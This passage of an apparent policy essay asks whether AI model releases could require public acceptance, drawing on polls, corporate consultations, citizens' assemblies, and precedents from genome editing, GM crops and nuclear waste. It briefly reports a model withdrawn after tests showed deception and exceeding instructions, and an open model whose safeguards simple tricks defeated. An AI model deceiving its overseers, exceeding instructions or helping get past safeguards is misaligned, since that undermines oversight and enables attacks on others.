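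American results are also a poor guide to opinion in other countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35 per cent of Americans say AI's impact on society today is negative, 10 per cent say it is positive, and most say it is mixed. A worldwide vote on a model could therefore go differently from an American one, but excitement about AI in general doesn't show how people would vote on a model that is good at hacking.

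### Asking about a release

Those polls measure moods, fears and views about speed. None of the questions in the table is about whether people would accept a particular model, or whether a company should have to wait if they refused. The 73 per cent who are concerned about human survival include people who think the danger is unlikely, and some of them may still want the next model.

A poll in September 2026 got closer to asking about the public's role. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whose campaign for Congress the AI industry had heavily opposed. The public is an easy choice over billionaires, though, and most of Bryson Gillette's respondents chose scientists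 or regulators when they could. The 1,502 voters in Bores's poll also ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, so many of them might not want to spend much time reading about a model before voting on it.

A pollster could measure acceptance by describing a real model, its test results and the main objections to releasing it, and then asking two questions. Should the company be free to release this model? If most people say no, should the company have to wait even if a regulator thinks the model is safe? The second question would separate people who want a public veto from people who only want a safety check.

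Many respondents wouldn't know whether they accept an AI model, so a survey's result could depend on how it counts them. Eileen Yam, a survey researcher at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that about a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some questions about AI, and that her team avoids technical terms such as "algorithmic bias". If 42 per cent of respondents accepted a model, 38 per cent refused it and 20 per cent were unsure, acceptance would be 52.5 per cent among people with an opinion, but 42 per cent if being unsure counted as refusal.

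*Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), the introduction to an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argues that polls show only broadly which rules people would support. That seems right, though polls could still warn a developer that a release would be very unpopular. They are too sensitive to wording to count as final permission.

### Facebook's votes

Facebook once let its users vote on its policies. In 2009, after users protested against a change to its terms of service, the company promised to hold a vote on any proposed change that attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company if more than 30 per cent of active users took part.

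Turnout in Facebook's user votes never came close to the level needed to bind the company. In December 2012 Facebook proposed several changes, including abolishing the votes. About 670,000 people voted, 88 per cent of them against. But Facebook had over a billion users, and the result would have been binding only if more than 300 million had taken part. The company treated the result as advice and made the changes. Frazier blames low turnout for the scheme's failure.

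The vote couldn't show what most users thought, however silence was counted. Some of the billion people who didn't vote presumably approved of the changes, but many had probably never heard of them. Facebook's rule treated their silence as acceptance. The *Statement on Superintelligence* treats silence as refusal, so a similar turnout rule based on it would have blocked every change, however harmless.

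The people who voted were volunteers, and people angry about a policy are more likely to volunteer. A random sample of 2,000 users would have been a better guide to what users wanted, even though 300 times as many people voted. Volunteers in GM Nation, Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified crops, also differed from the wider public.

Turnout is usually much higher when a question shares a ballot with an election. In the Florida Keys, over 40,000 people voted on the mosquito trial on the day of the 2016 presidential election. But AI companies release new models every few months, too often for each one to be put to a vote at an election. A government could instead put one general question about AI on the ballot every two years, such as whether to let a regulator approve new models. That would give the public a say over how models are approved, but not over any particular model.

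### What the AI companies tried

Citizens' assemblies and similar exercises are meant to show what the public would think if everyone had time to study the question. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all tried some form of public consultation.

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans which principles an AI model should follow. Participants could propose principles and vote on other people's. Anthropic removed duplicates, edited the rest slightly and trained a research model on them. Landemore reports that in some areas this model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles in training a model that it released, but the company had chosen the question, edited the answers and decided what to keep.

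The company has since interviewed many more people but asked them less ambitious questions. Over one week in 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which a small internal team had written with help from the model and a few outside experts, but without involving the public.

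OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also in 2023, paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of asking the public about AI. The programme produced prototypes rather than decisions, and Landemore, who advised it, complains that its reach never came close to OpenAI's.

Meta's Community Forums involved more discussion. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. Meta ran two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people from several countries, on how chatbots should handle matters such as cultural differences, stored data and openness with users. The results informed Meta's policies and products, but Meta was free to ignore them. Alice Siu, whose Stanford laboratory helped run the 2022 forum, still complained three years later that the same small circles of people often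 set the rules for AI behind closed doors (Siu, 2025, *Let the Public Govern AI*).

Ovadya and colleagues rate some of these exercises on their scale of democracy levels, which runs from 0, where a company decides alone, to 5. At level 1 the company can ignore the public's advice, and at level 4 a binding process starts automatically.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Effect | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
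| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an AI model | A research model, and one principle in a released model | Between 0 and 1 |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs | Ten funded teams | Ways to consult the public | Prototypes | At most 1 |
| Meta's Community Forums | Nearly 6,500 people, then over 1,000 each time | Virtual reality, then chatbots | Advice to the company | 1 |
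| Facebook's votes | Any user who chose to vote | Facebook's policies | Advice, because turnout was too low | 4 in theory, 1 in practice |

Ovadya and colleagues give the ratings for Anthropic and the Community Forums, and the other two ratings follow from their definitions. Under Facebook's scheme, 7,000 comments automatically triggered a potentially binding vote, but the 30 per cent threshold left the company in control.

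Anthropic could have reached level 2 by deciding in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could reject them. It could have reached level 3 by promising to adopt whatever principles resulted. Even then, the public would have influenced how a model behaved but not whether Anthropic released it.

A high level isn't enough to make an exercise democratic. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at level 4, but Meta didn't design it to represent users. The Community Forums were meant to be representative but had no power. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants are well informed, whether anyone can manipulate the process, and whether the company can legally bind itself to the result. They argue that giving a poor process more power could bind a company to a bad decision.

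### Proposals for something stronger

Landemore's plan from August 2026 has three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the last:

1. The big AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models combine the answers into a draft within months, with separate results for different regions.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems running the discussions, and correct it.
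3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums. A global assembly then approves, changes or replaces the earlier text.

The result would be a constitution for AI. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would have no court to enforce it, but governments and campaigners could shame anyone who ignored it. It could include a rule about releases, such as a ban on publishing the weights of a model that can design viruses. People would still have to decide whether the rule applied to a particular model.

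*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. It compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter will settle for a hare if he doesn't trust the others. Landemore and Tang think companies and countries would likewise prefer to slow down if they were confident that their rivals would too.

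Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 4, racing ahead while its rival slows down at 3, racing against its rival at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If the rival slows down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to the company and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is the better choice if *p* is greater than two-thirds. Evaluators with access to both companies might raise *p*, but Landemore and Tang want a witness that all sides find credible, and they doubt that a rival would trust evaluators whom the companies had engaged and who used the companies' definitions of risk.

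Whether trust would prevent a race depends on what the companies and governments actually prefer. If racing ahead alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the company would race however much it trusted its rival. Hendrix quotes Donald Trump as saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests he wouldn't prefer to cooperate. Landemore and Tang's assembly would also address the speed of development, so its approval wouldn't show that people accepted a particular model.

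Frazier's council is more modest and more detailed. One hundred randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month course on AI. They would select three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would analyse the candidates and could call the council back if a constitution became inadequate. A company would have to train its models on one of the three constitutions to win federal contracts.

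The council would have real influence, because few companies want to lose the government as a customer, but it couldn't stop a release. A company that gave up federal contracts could train its model on any constitution it liked and sell the model to everyone else.

An older proposal comes closer to requiring public acceptance. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the board with one, according to Democracy Without Borders. If that board had to approve each new model, members of the public could refuse a release, but they would have no power over OpenAI's competitors.

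### Who would be in the room?

On a council of 100, the margin of error on a close vote would be about 10 percentage points even if everyone invited agreed to serve, so a slim majority on the council might not match a majority in the country. A group that made up 1 per cent of the population would have no member about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Organisers can reserve places for groups they think of, such as rural voters or people over 70, but probably not for everyone a new model might harm.

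Many people would turn down the invitation. Someone with a demanding job or small children can't easily give up three months for training. Good pay and childcare would help, but a council would probably still have too many people who are retired or already interested in AI.

A world assembly would be harder still. If 100 seats were divided by population, India and China would together get about 35 and the United States only four. The American government might not accept that assembly's decision about an American company. If the United States got more seats for that reason, the assembly would be less representative of the world's people.

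AI might help consult more people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes software that can sort and summarise comments from far more people than could fit in a hall. But 81,000 separate interviews aren't equivalent to an assembly, because the participants never hear each other's reasons. A consultation through chatbots also misses people who don't use them, including some who would bear the risks of a release.

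### How much influence would the companies have?

The AI companies would run most of Landemore's first tier, even though they have billions of dollars at stake. Their chatbots would ask the questions and their models would summarise the answers. A company could skew the results in its favour without inventing any responses. For example, its chatbot could ask about curing cancer before job losses, or its summary could describe strong objections as "some concerns".

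Landemore admits that these models aren't neutral. She cites an *Economist* investigation that found they often had more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries, and tended to flatten moral differences between people. She suggests having several models discuss the answers to create a record of their disagreements, but recognises that a few companies would still control all of them. Publishing the original answers, with names removed, would be a better check, because critics could compare them with the summary.

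Frazier's council has a similar weakness. Experts from government and industry would write its training materials, and AI companies would submit some of the constitutions. This is partly unavoidable, because the companies know more about their models than anyone else. But a council could give the companies' critics equal time and let its members choose some of the witnesses. Ovadya and colleagues note that experienced third parties often organise assemblies. If a company pays the organiser, it should pay in advance and have no power to cancel the contract because it dislikes where the discussion is going.

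The companies might also lobby or threaten assembly members, especially during a two-year term. Trial jurors serve for a much shorter time, and courts can keep their names secret. An assembly that met for a few weekends would be harder to influence, though its members would have less time to learn.

### What could an assembly competently decide?

The usual objection is that ordinary people don't understand AI well enough. Whether that matters depends on what they have to decide.

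People without technical training can say how much risk they would accept in return for better medicine, or whether they would mind losing human translators. These are questions about values, on which experts have no special authority. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 randomly selected people met from 2019 to 2020, turned a national target for cutting emissions into detailed proposals while trying to share the costs fairly. Parliament later weakened many of these proposals, as tends to happen when an assembly can only advise.

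A citizens' assembly is much less suited to working out what went wrong with a model. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed deception and a tendency to exceed instructions. Specialists had to run and interpret those tests, probably in a hurry. A hundred citizens would have added little, and showing them exactly how a model breaks into computers could create new dangers.

An assembly could instead have decided beforehand how much deception was acceptable. A year later, it could have checked whether OpenAI had kept to that limit and told the public the truth. The same approach would work for emergencies. An assembly couldn't have met in time to consider the government's order in June that led Anthropic to switch off two models. But it could have set conditions for such orders in advance, such as requiring officials to give reasons within a week, and examined afterwards whether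 the order was justified.

This division of labour is sensible, but experts would still have a lot of power because they would turn the assembly's judgement into tests. Suppose an assembly decides that a model may add no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a man-made epidemic. No test can measure a probability like that, so experts might instead measure whether beginners with the model do better at laboratory tasks than beginners with a search engine, and then choose a pass mark. A lenient pass mark could allow a model that the assembly would have refused. The experts should therefore explain the mark to the assembly and ask it to approve the mark before any testing.

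### If the assembly and the public disagree

Another problem is that the members of an assembly that works well stop resembling the public, because after several weekends of hearing evidence they know things that most people don't. They might then accept a model that most people oppose in polls, or reject one that most people want to use.

Supporters of assemblies would trust the informed view, which is reasonable for technical or unfamiliar questions. But an assembly of 100 people accepting a model doesn't mean the public has accepted it. Everyone else would have to trust the assembly, and they have less reason to if they have never heard of it or think the companies chose its witnesses.

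Some governments have put a citizens' assembly's recommendations to a referendum. In Ireland, an assembly recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove it. In British Columbia, an assembly almost unanimously recommended a new voting system in 2004. The following year 58 per cent of voters supported it, but the government had set the threshold at 60 per cent, so the old system stayed.

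A government could use the same procedure to set a general rule about releases. An assembly would propose how much risk is acceptable, and the whole electorate would accept or reject the proposal. Most voters would know much less than the assembly's members, but they could read the assembly's reasons and would have a direct say.

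## What happened when other technologies had to win acceptance first?

The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for proof of safety and "strong public buy-in". A reader commenting on the post by thezvi asked whether any technology had ever met those criteria. The reader listed fire, the printing press, the chemical industry, cars, television and mobile phones, and thought that all of them had caused a moral panic. If that is right, an acceptance requirement holds AI to a standard that would have stopped much of what people now rely on.

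The reader is probably right about the items on the list. Nobody held a vote on cars before the first ones were driven on the roads. But newspapers can be full of alarm about television while most families are saving up for a set, so a moral panic isn't the same as a public refusal. The list also leaves out technologies whose supporters promised to win acceptance first, or had a legal duty to do so. Heritable genome editing, genetically modified crops in Britain and underground stores for nuclear waste all faced some version of this test, with very different results.

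### Heritable genome editing

Editing the genes of an egg, a sperm or an embryo changes the germline, so the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations, whereas editing a patient's blood cells affects only that patient. In 2015 researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reported using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Britain's Royal Society and two American science academies held an international summit on which uses of human gene editing to allow.

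The summit's organising committee said it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in the clinic until researchers had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy questions and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Each proposed use needed its own consensus, so agreement on preventing a fatal disease would not have covered making children taller.

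The committee wanted many nations to help form this consensus. It named scientists, ethicists, healthcare providers, patients and their families, people with disabilities, policymakers, regulators, research funders, faith leaders, campaigners, industry and the general public. But it didn't specify who would get a vote, how to weigh a faith leader's objection against a patient's hopes, or how to tell when the discussion was over.

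In *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, Françoise Baylis (2017) asked how anyone would recognise such a consensus. Baylis, a Canadian philosopher who had sat on the committee, said she had no complete answer, but looked for one in communities that decide by consensus without requiring everyone to agree. Navajo discussions continue until people are unanimous or the opponents no longer think it worth pressing their view. Quakers look for a shared direction that some members may not fully endorse. At a women's peace camp in the 1980s, consensus meant that nobody felt misunderstood or denied a proper hearing.

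All of these are easier to reach than unanimity, because dissenters only have to let a decision stand. But they work for people who can meet and tell each other when they have finished objecting. Eight billion people can't do that, and someone who believes that an embryo is a person has no obvious reason to stop objecting.

The consensus condition didn't last long enough for anyone to try to meet it. In February 2017, fourteen months after the summit, a committee of the two American academies concluded that clinical trials of heritable editing "should be permitted" for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. The committee still wanted public discussion, but about whether to allow enhancement as well as treatment. Baylis objected that the committee never defined the public, and suspected that its members thought they could eventually meet the safety condition but not the consensus condition.

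In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Critics around the world accused him of defying an international consensus. In *Human Genome Editing*, a 2019 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Baylis tried to work out which consensus they meant and found three possibilities.

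The political consensus against heritable genetic changes was fairly solid. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty, prohibited them in the 29 countries that had ratified it. A 2014 survey of 39 countries found that 25 banned them by law and four by official guidelines. The United States blocked them indirectly, by forbidding its regulators to review proposed trials, and the position in the other nine was unclear. Scientists disagreed over whether to impose a moratorium or proceed cautiously. The broad societal consensus set as a condition in 2015 had not yet been reached, so He could only have violated the duty to wait for it.

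A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally. It relied on ordinary medical law and didn't have to decide what counted as a broad societal consensus.

The second international summit opened within days of He's announcement, and its closing statement dropped the phrase. The organisers now wanted a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway", meaning an orderly route from the laboratory to the clinic. Alta Charo, one of them, argued that a global consensus was "simply impossible" and that nobody had explained how to establish one, whether by majority, polling or voting. Baylis replied that people who accused He of breaking a consensus evidently believed one could exist. This reply doesn't quite work, because those critics agreed only that He should have waited, which doesn't require agreeing on what would justify going ahead. Baylis also suggested that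 scientists disliked the condition because it would have forced them to share their power to decide. That is more persuasive, since the presidents of three of the academies soon called for a broad scientific consensus instead, and wanted society's agreement on how to proceed rather than on whether to.

Later proposals narrowed this condition or dropped it. In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing, under which each country would need a broad societal consensus "in the nation" before going ahead. The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’* argues that even national consensus is unattainable, partly because people disagree about the moral status of embryos. An international commission's 2020 report covered the scientific and technical questions and mostly left out the social ones,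 a division that Scully, in *Heritable human genome editing*, considers artificial. The third summit, in London in 2023, still judged heritable editing unacceptable, but it did not include societal consensus in its minimum conditions, which were safety, legal permission and proper oversight.

In 2026, people still quote the consensus condition, but no clinic has a legal duty to satisfy it. The legal limits come from treaties and national laws, where they exist. Waiting has probably done only modest harm so far, because many couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can have their embryos tested instead. Waiting has also spared children from edits that are in the wrong place or reach only some of their cells.

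Britain handled a related technique more successfully. Mitochondrial donation replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and can also make a change that children inherit. Parliament legalised it in 2015, and the fertility regulator approved its use in December 2016. By then a New York clinic had modified an embryo in the United States and transferred it to the mother in Mexico to avoid American law, and the child had been born in April 2016. Patients and doctors who don't want to wait for approval in one country can travel to another.

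### GM crops in Britain

In 2003 Britain's government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops commercially. Retailers had already withdrawn a GM tomato paste, and protesters had attacked trial fields. An advisory commission recommended a public debate. The government ran one, called GM Nation, for six weeks that summer, alongside separate reviews of the science and the economics.

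The organisers began well by holding nine preliminary workshops, eight of them with people who weren't involved in the controversy, so that ordinary worries would shape the questions. Anyone could then attend the public meetings, fill in a questionnaire, or both. Because this would attract people with strong opinions, the organisers also recruited ten small groups to reflect the wider population, and had them study the subject and keep diaries for two weeks between meetings. The debate's official evaluators (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005, *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*) added a national survey, whose results appear in Ipsos' *GM Food*.

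| | Open debate | Recruited groups | National survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 20,000 at meetings; over 36,500 questionnaires | 77, in ten groups | 1,363 |
| How they joined | Chose to take part | Recruited as a cross-section of the public | Representative sample, interviewed at home |
| Main result | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain; 2% would accept them in any circumstances | Against growing them soon, but preferred delay to abandonment | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, 39% did neither |

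The 54 per cent and 36 per cent figures come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure bias. But Rowe and colleagues also asked the national sample the questionnaire's own attitude questions, and found that people who took part in the debate were more negative about GM food than the public was.

The industry's trade body went further and claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 per cent of the questionnaires. The journalist Michael McCarthy reported that Malcolm Grant, who chaired the debate, rejected this. The official report, excerpted in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), describes a check of 200 written comments that found only three people using the same prepared list of questions. That is decent evidence against mass copying. However, campaigners could also have urged their supporters to take part, which would be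 legitimate but would still make the result a poor guide to national opinion.

The recruited groups are harder to interpret. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that they had more doubts than people in the open debate and were readier to see benefits, such as cheaper medicines. Over two weeks of study, they became more worried about the risks but also more convinced of the medical benefits. The organisers concluded that attitudes harden as people learn more. Even a random group of 77 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the groups are better evidence of how people reason than of how many hold a view.

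The survey also shows that the level of acceptance depends heavily on how it is defined. Only 13 per cent of respondents supported GM food, but 27 per cent found it acceptable and 40 per cent found it unacceptable. While 81 per cent thought the general public should have a part in decisions about it, only 45 per cent wanted to be consulted personally.

On 9 March 2004 Margaret Beckett, Britain's environment secretary, announced that the government would agree in principle to one GM crop, a maize that tolerates weedkiller, subject to two further conditions. It would oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested. Both decisions followed from field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife. According to Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament's debates, the opposition spokesman John Whittingdale asked what the point of the public debate had been if ministers ignored it. Beckett replied that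 the advisory commission had never intended it as a referendum.

Whittingdale also told Parliament that the debate had shown that 90 per cent of the public opposed commercial growing. That was a large exaggeration, given that 54 per cent of a self-selected group had rejected the crops outright. But ministers had invited this kind of argument by holding a big public debate without first deciding what its result would affect. In *Conduct of the GM public debate*, a House of Commons committee called the exercise an opportunity missed, partly because the two reviews and the trial results came out too late to inform it.

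Three weeks after Beckett's announcement, opponents got most of what they wanted anyway when Bayer CropScience, the only company authorised to grow GM maize in Britain, abandoned its variety. *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (Times Higher Education, 2004) reports that the company blamed the government's conditions and another open-ended delay, and that officials then expected no GM crops in the country for the foreseeable future. Rowe and colleagues judged that the public debate had only a minor influence on policy. Public hostility may have mattered more, by making ministers cautious and sales uncertain.

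Britain probably lost little from the delay at first. The government's economic study found that existing GM crops offered British farmers only small benefits, though later ones might offer more. The loss from not growing the later crops is much harder to estimate.

### Nuclear waste in Sweden and Nevada

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries that have it plan to bury it. Sweden let the places that might host the burial site veto it. The United States chose a site and let the state where it was located object afterwards.

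Starting in 1992, the Swedish nuclear waste company SKB wrote to every municipality in Sweden asking for volunteers to host a disposal site for spent nuclear fuel, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007). It first investigated sites in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, but voters in both rejected it in local referendums. SKB accepted the results and concentrated on communities that already had nuclear facilities. It eventually proposed to pack the fuel at Oskarshamn and bury it at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar.

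Both municipalities could veto the plan under Sweden's Environmental Code (World Nuclear News, *Swedish government gives go-ahead for used fuel repository*). Oskarshamn's council approved its part in June 2018. Östhammar's followed on 13 October 2020, by 38 votes to seven with three abstentions (Dalton, 2020, *Sweden / Municipality Approves Repository Plans, Paving Way For Gov’t Go-Ahead*). The councillors seem to have represented their voters well, since 82 per cent of respondents in a local poll that year favoured the repository (*Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*). The national government approved the plan in January 2022, about 30 years after the first letters.

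The vote wasn't perfect. *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*, an account by the environmental group MKG, reports that some councillors asked why they were in such a hurry when a review of relevant experimental results was still under way. People in Östhammar were also used to living beside a nuclear plant, and many depended on it for work. A company that keeps asking until it finds such a town wins acceptance from people who may not be typical of those who refused.

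In the United States, Congress decided in 1987 that the country's nuclear waste would go under Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. The government spent 12 years and $6.8 billion studying the site, according to PBS (2002), and President George W. Bush approved it on 15 February 2002. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, vetoed the decision on 8 April, as the law allowed. But a simple majority in both houses of Congress could override him, and the House voted to do so by 306 to 117 on 8 May. The Senate followed on 9 July. The often-quoted 60–39 Senate vote was on a procedural question, and senators then approved the site by voice vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs Nevada Nuclear Waste Site*.

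Nevada's political resistance lasted much longer than its legal veto, which held for three months. In 2010 the Energy Department stopped trying to license the site and Congress stopped paying for it. The first Trump administration asked for money to revive the project in three successive budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but never succeeded in reviving it. Most of the waste is still at the power plants that produced it.

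The stalemate has been expensive. The government had signed contracts to take the fuel, and power companies sued when it didn't. RadWaste Monitor put the payments at $7.4 billion by late 2018. *America Can’t Duck and Cover From Washington’s Nuclear Waste Disposal Failure*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that wants to change the system, cites an official audit that put taxpayers' liability at $44.5 billion. Overriding Nevada's veto didn't save the time it was meant to save, but it didn't cause all of that expense, because a search for volunteers would also have taken decades and might have failed.

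In July 2026 the government tried something closer to the Swedish approach. Natter (2026) reports in *Nuclear Waste Could Be Headed to Five States in New US Plan* that Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana, Idaho and Oklahoma offered to take waste in return for federal help with new reactors. Meanwhile, Nevada's senators introduced a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain for good, which *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) says fits the White House's plan. The five agreements aren't binding, and state governments made them, so towns near the proposed sites may still object.

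Local communities can easily disagree with the larger jurisdictions around them about whether to accept a technology. Officials in Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, have supported the proposed nuclear waste repository there, while the state of Nevada has fought it. In the Florida Keys, the community of Key Haven rejected the release of genetically modified mosquitoes, while the wider county accepted it.

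Despite that problem, a local veto suits a fixed site well. Most of the risk stays in one place, so it is fairly clear whom to ask, and the people who accept the risk can receive jobs or money in return. A refusal also leaves everyone else free to look for another site, as the rest of Sweden was after Storuman and Malå refused to take the country's waste.

### How far the cases apply to AI

The objection that no technology has ever passed such a test is therefore false, but the only clear pass in these cases was a town's vote to accept an underground site.

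| | Whose view counted | What counted as acceptance | Did refusal hold? | What delay cost or saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable genome editing | In theory, all of society; in practice, scientific bodies and legislatures | A consensus that nobody defined | Partly: bans held in many countries, but He went ahead | Postponed treatment for a few families; spared children from an unproven technique |
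| GM crops in Britain | Ministers and their scientific advisers; the public could comment | Nothing the public did could count as final acceptance | In effect, because the company withdrew | Small losses at first; later ones unknown |
| Nuclear waste in Sweden | Two municipal councils, then the national government | A majority vote in each council | Yes, in the north | About 30 years, but a site with local support |
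| Yucca Mountain | Congress; Nevada could object | A majority in both houses | Not in law, but in practice since 2010 | Billions of dollars, and still no repository |

Under a system like Sweden's, a town could veto a data centre, but an AI model has no single host town like Östhammar. A refusal that applied only in Sweden wouldn't protect it from attacks launched with the model abroad, and one that stopped the release everywhere would give Sweden too much power by letting it decide for the whole world, a power Storuman never had.

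GM crops are a closer match, because pollen drifts into fields whose owners never agreed to it. In the open debate, 18 per cent of respondents would have accepted the crops only if there was no risk of contaminating other crops. Beckett proposed a code of practice for farmers who wanted to grow them, and compensation, funded by the GM industry, for neighbours who lost money. AI companies could pay into a similar fund for victims of attacks that used their models. But a farmer can test his harvest for GM material, while a hospital may never find out which model an attacker used. The fund would therefore probably have to pay without proof of whose model it was.

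AI also differs from GM food in how many willing users it needs. GM food companies depended on ordinary shoppers, so widespread reluctance to eat GM food could hurt a company even when the government had approved it. An AI model that most people dislike can still make money from the rest, and developers can release open weights without any paying customers. In this respect AI is more like genome editing, where one willing doctor and a few willing patients were enough to go ahead.

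Delay also has different consequences for AI. Sweden's fuel stayed in storage while the councils decided, but a developer that waits for public acceptance may find that a competitor has released something similar in the meantime. The public would then have given up the benefits without avoiding the danger. The wait could also give hospitals and water companies time to repair their systems. Thirty years is too long for a model that will be obsolete within one, but GM Nation's six weeks were too short even for a debate that ministers were free to ignore.

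The genome-editing case is the most worrying for anyone who wants to put "strong public buy-in" into practice, because the 2015 summit's condition was worded so similarly. The summit gave no organisation the job of deciding whether a consensus existed, so the academies could quietly replace the condition when it became inconvenient. Sweden's law, by contrast, named the councils that had to vote, so SKB couldn't proceed by redefining what the vote meant.

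For AI, Britain's treatment of mitochondrial donation is probably a better model than either a worldwide consensus or a local veto. Once the evidence had been published and the public had debated the question, a parliament could decide which kinds of system to allow and leave a regulator to approve each system. This would give the public a real say through its representatives and could keep pace with new releases. It would not stop developers from going to a country with looser rules, as one clinic did when it went to Mexico to carry out mitochondrial donation.

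## Could an acceptance requirement be enforced?

If a government makes its own developers wait for public approval, people may be able to download a similar model from a developer in another country, whereas patients who want mitochondrial donation have to travel to a country that allows it. How much the rule achieves depends largely on how soon a similar model appears elsewhere.

### How soon do rivals catch up?

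The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a combined index of tests to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, from China, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

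The lags at release for Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were 71, 130, 95 and 64 days, an average of 90, so three months is a fair summary. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average of four months in early 2026.

The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. An earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on private ones. Developers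 can train for questions they have seen, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth.

Suppose an assembly needs nine months to decide on a model that its developer could release today, and a comparable open model appears in three months. If the requirement binds only closed developers, it delays access to the capability by at most three months, even if the assembly refuses the release. If the assembly approves it, the delay is either the time taken to decide or the time until the open model appears, whichever is shorter.

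| Estimate of the lag | Lag in months | Capability withheld by a nine-month decision |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | About 3 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | 4–7 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, hacking | 6–7 | 6–7 months |
| Earlier comparison, private tests | 8–10 | 8–9 months |

With a three-month lag, the assembly would continue meeting for six months after the open model came out. During that time, people could download the open model and remove its safeguards, while the hosted model, which its developer could monitor and switch off, remained unreleased.

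Something like this happened in 2026 without any assembly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April. In August Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, but by mid-September it was an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview can, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's figures also suggest that the head start ended within months.

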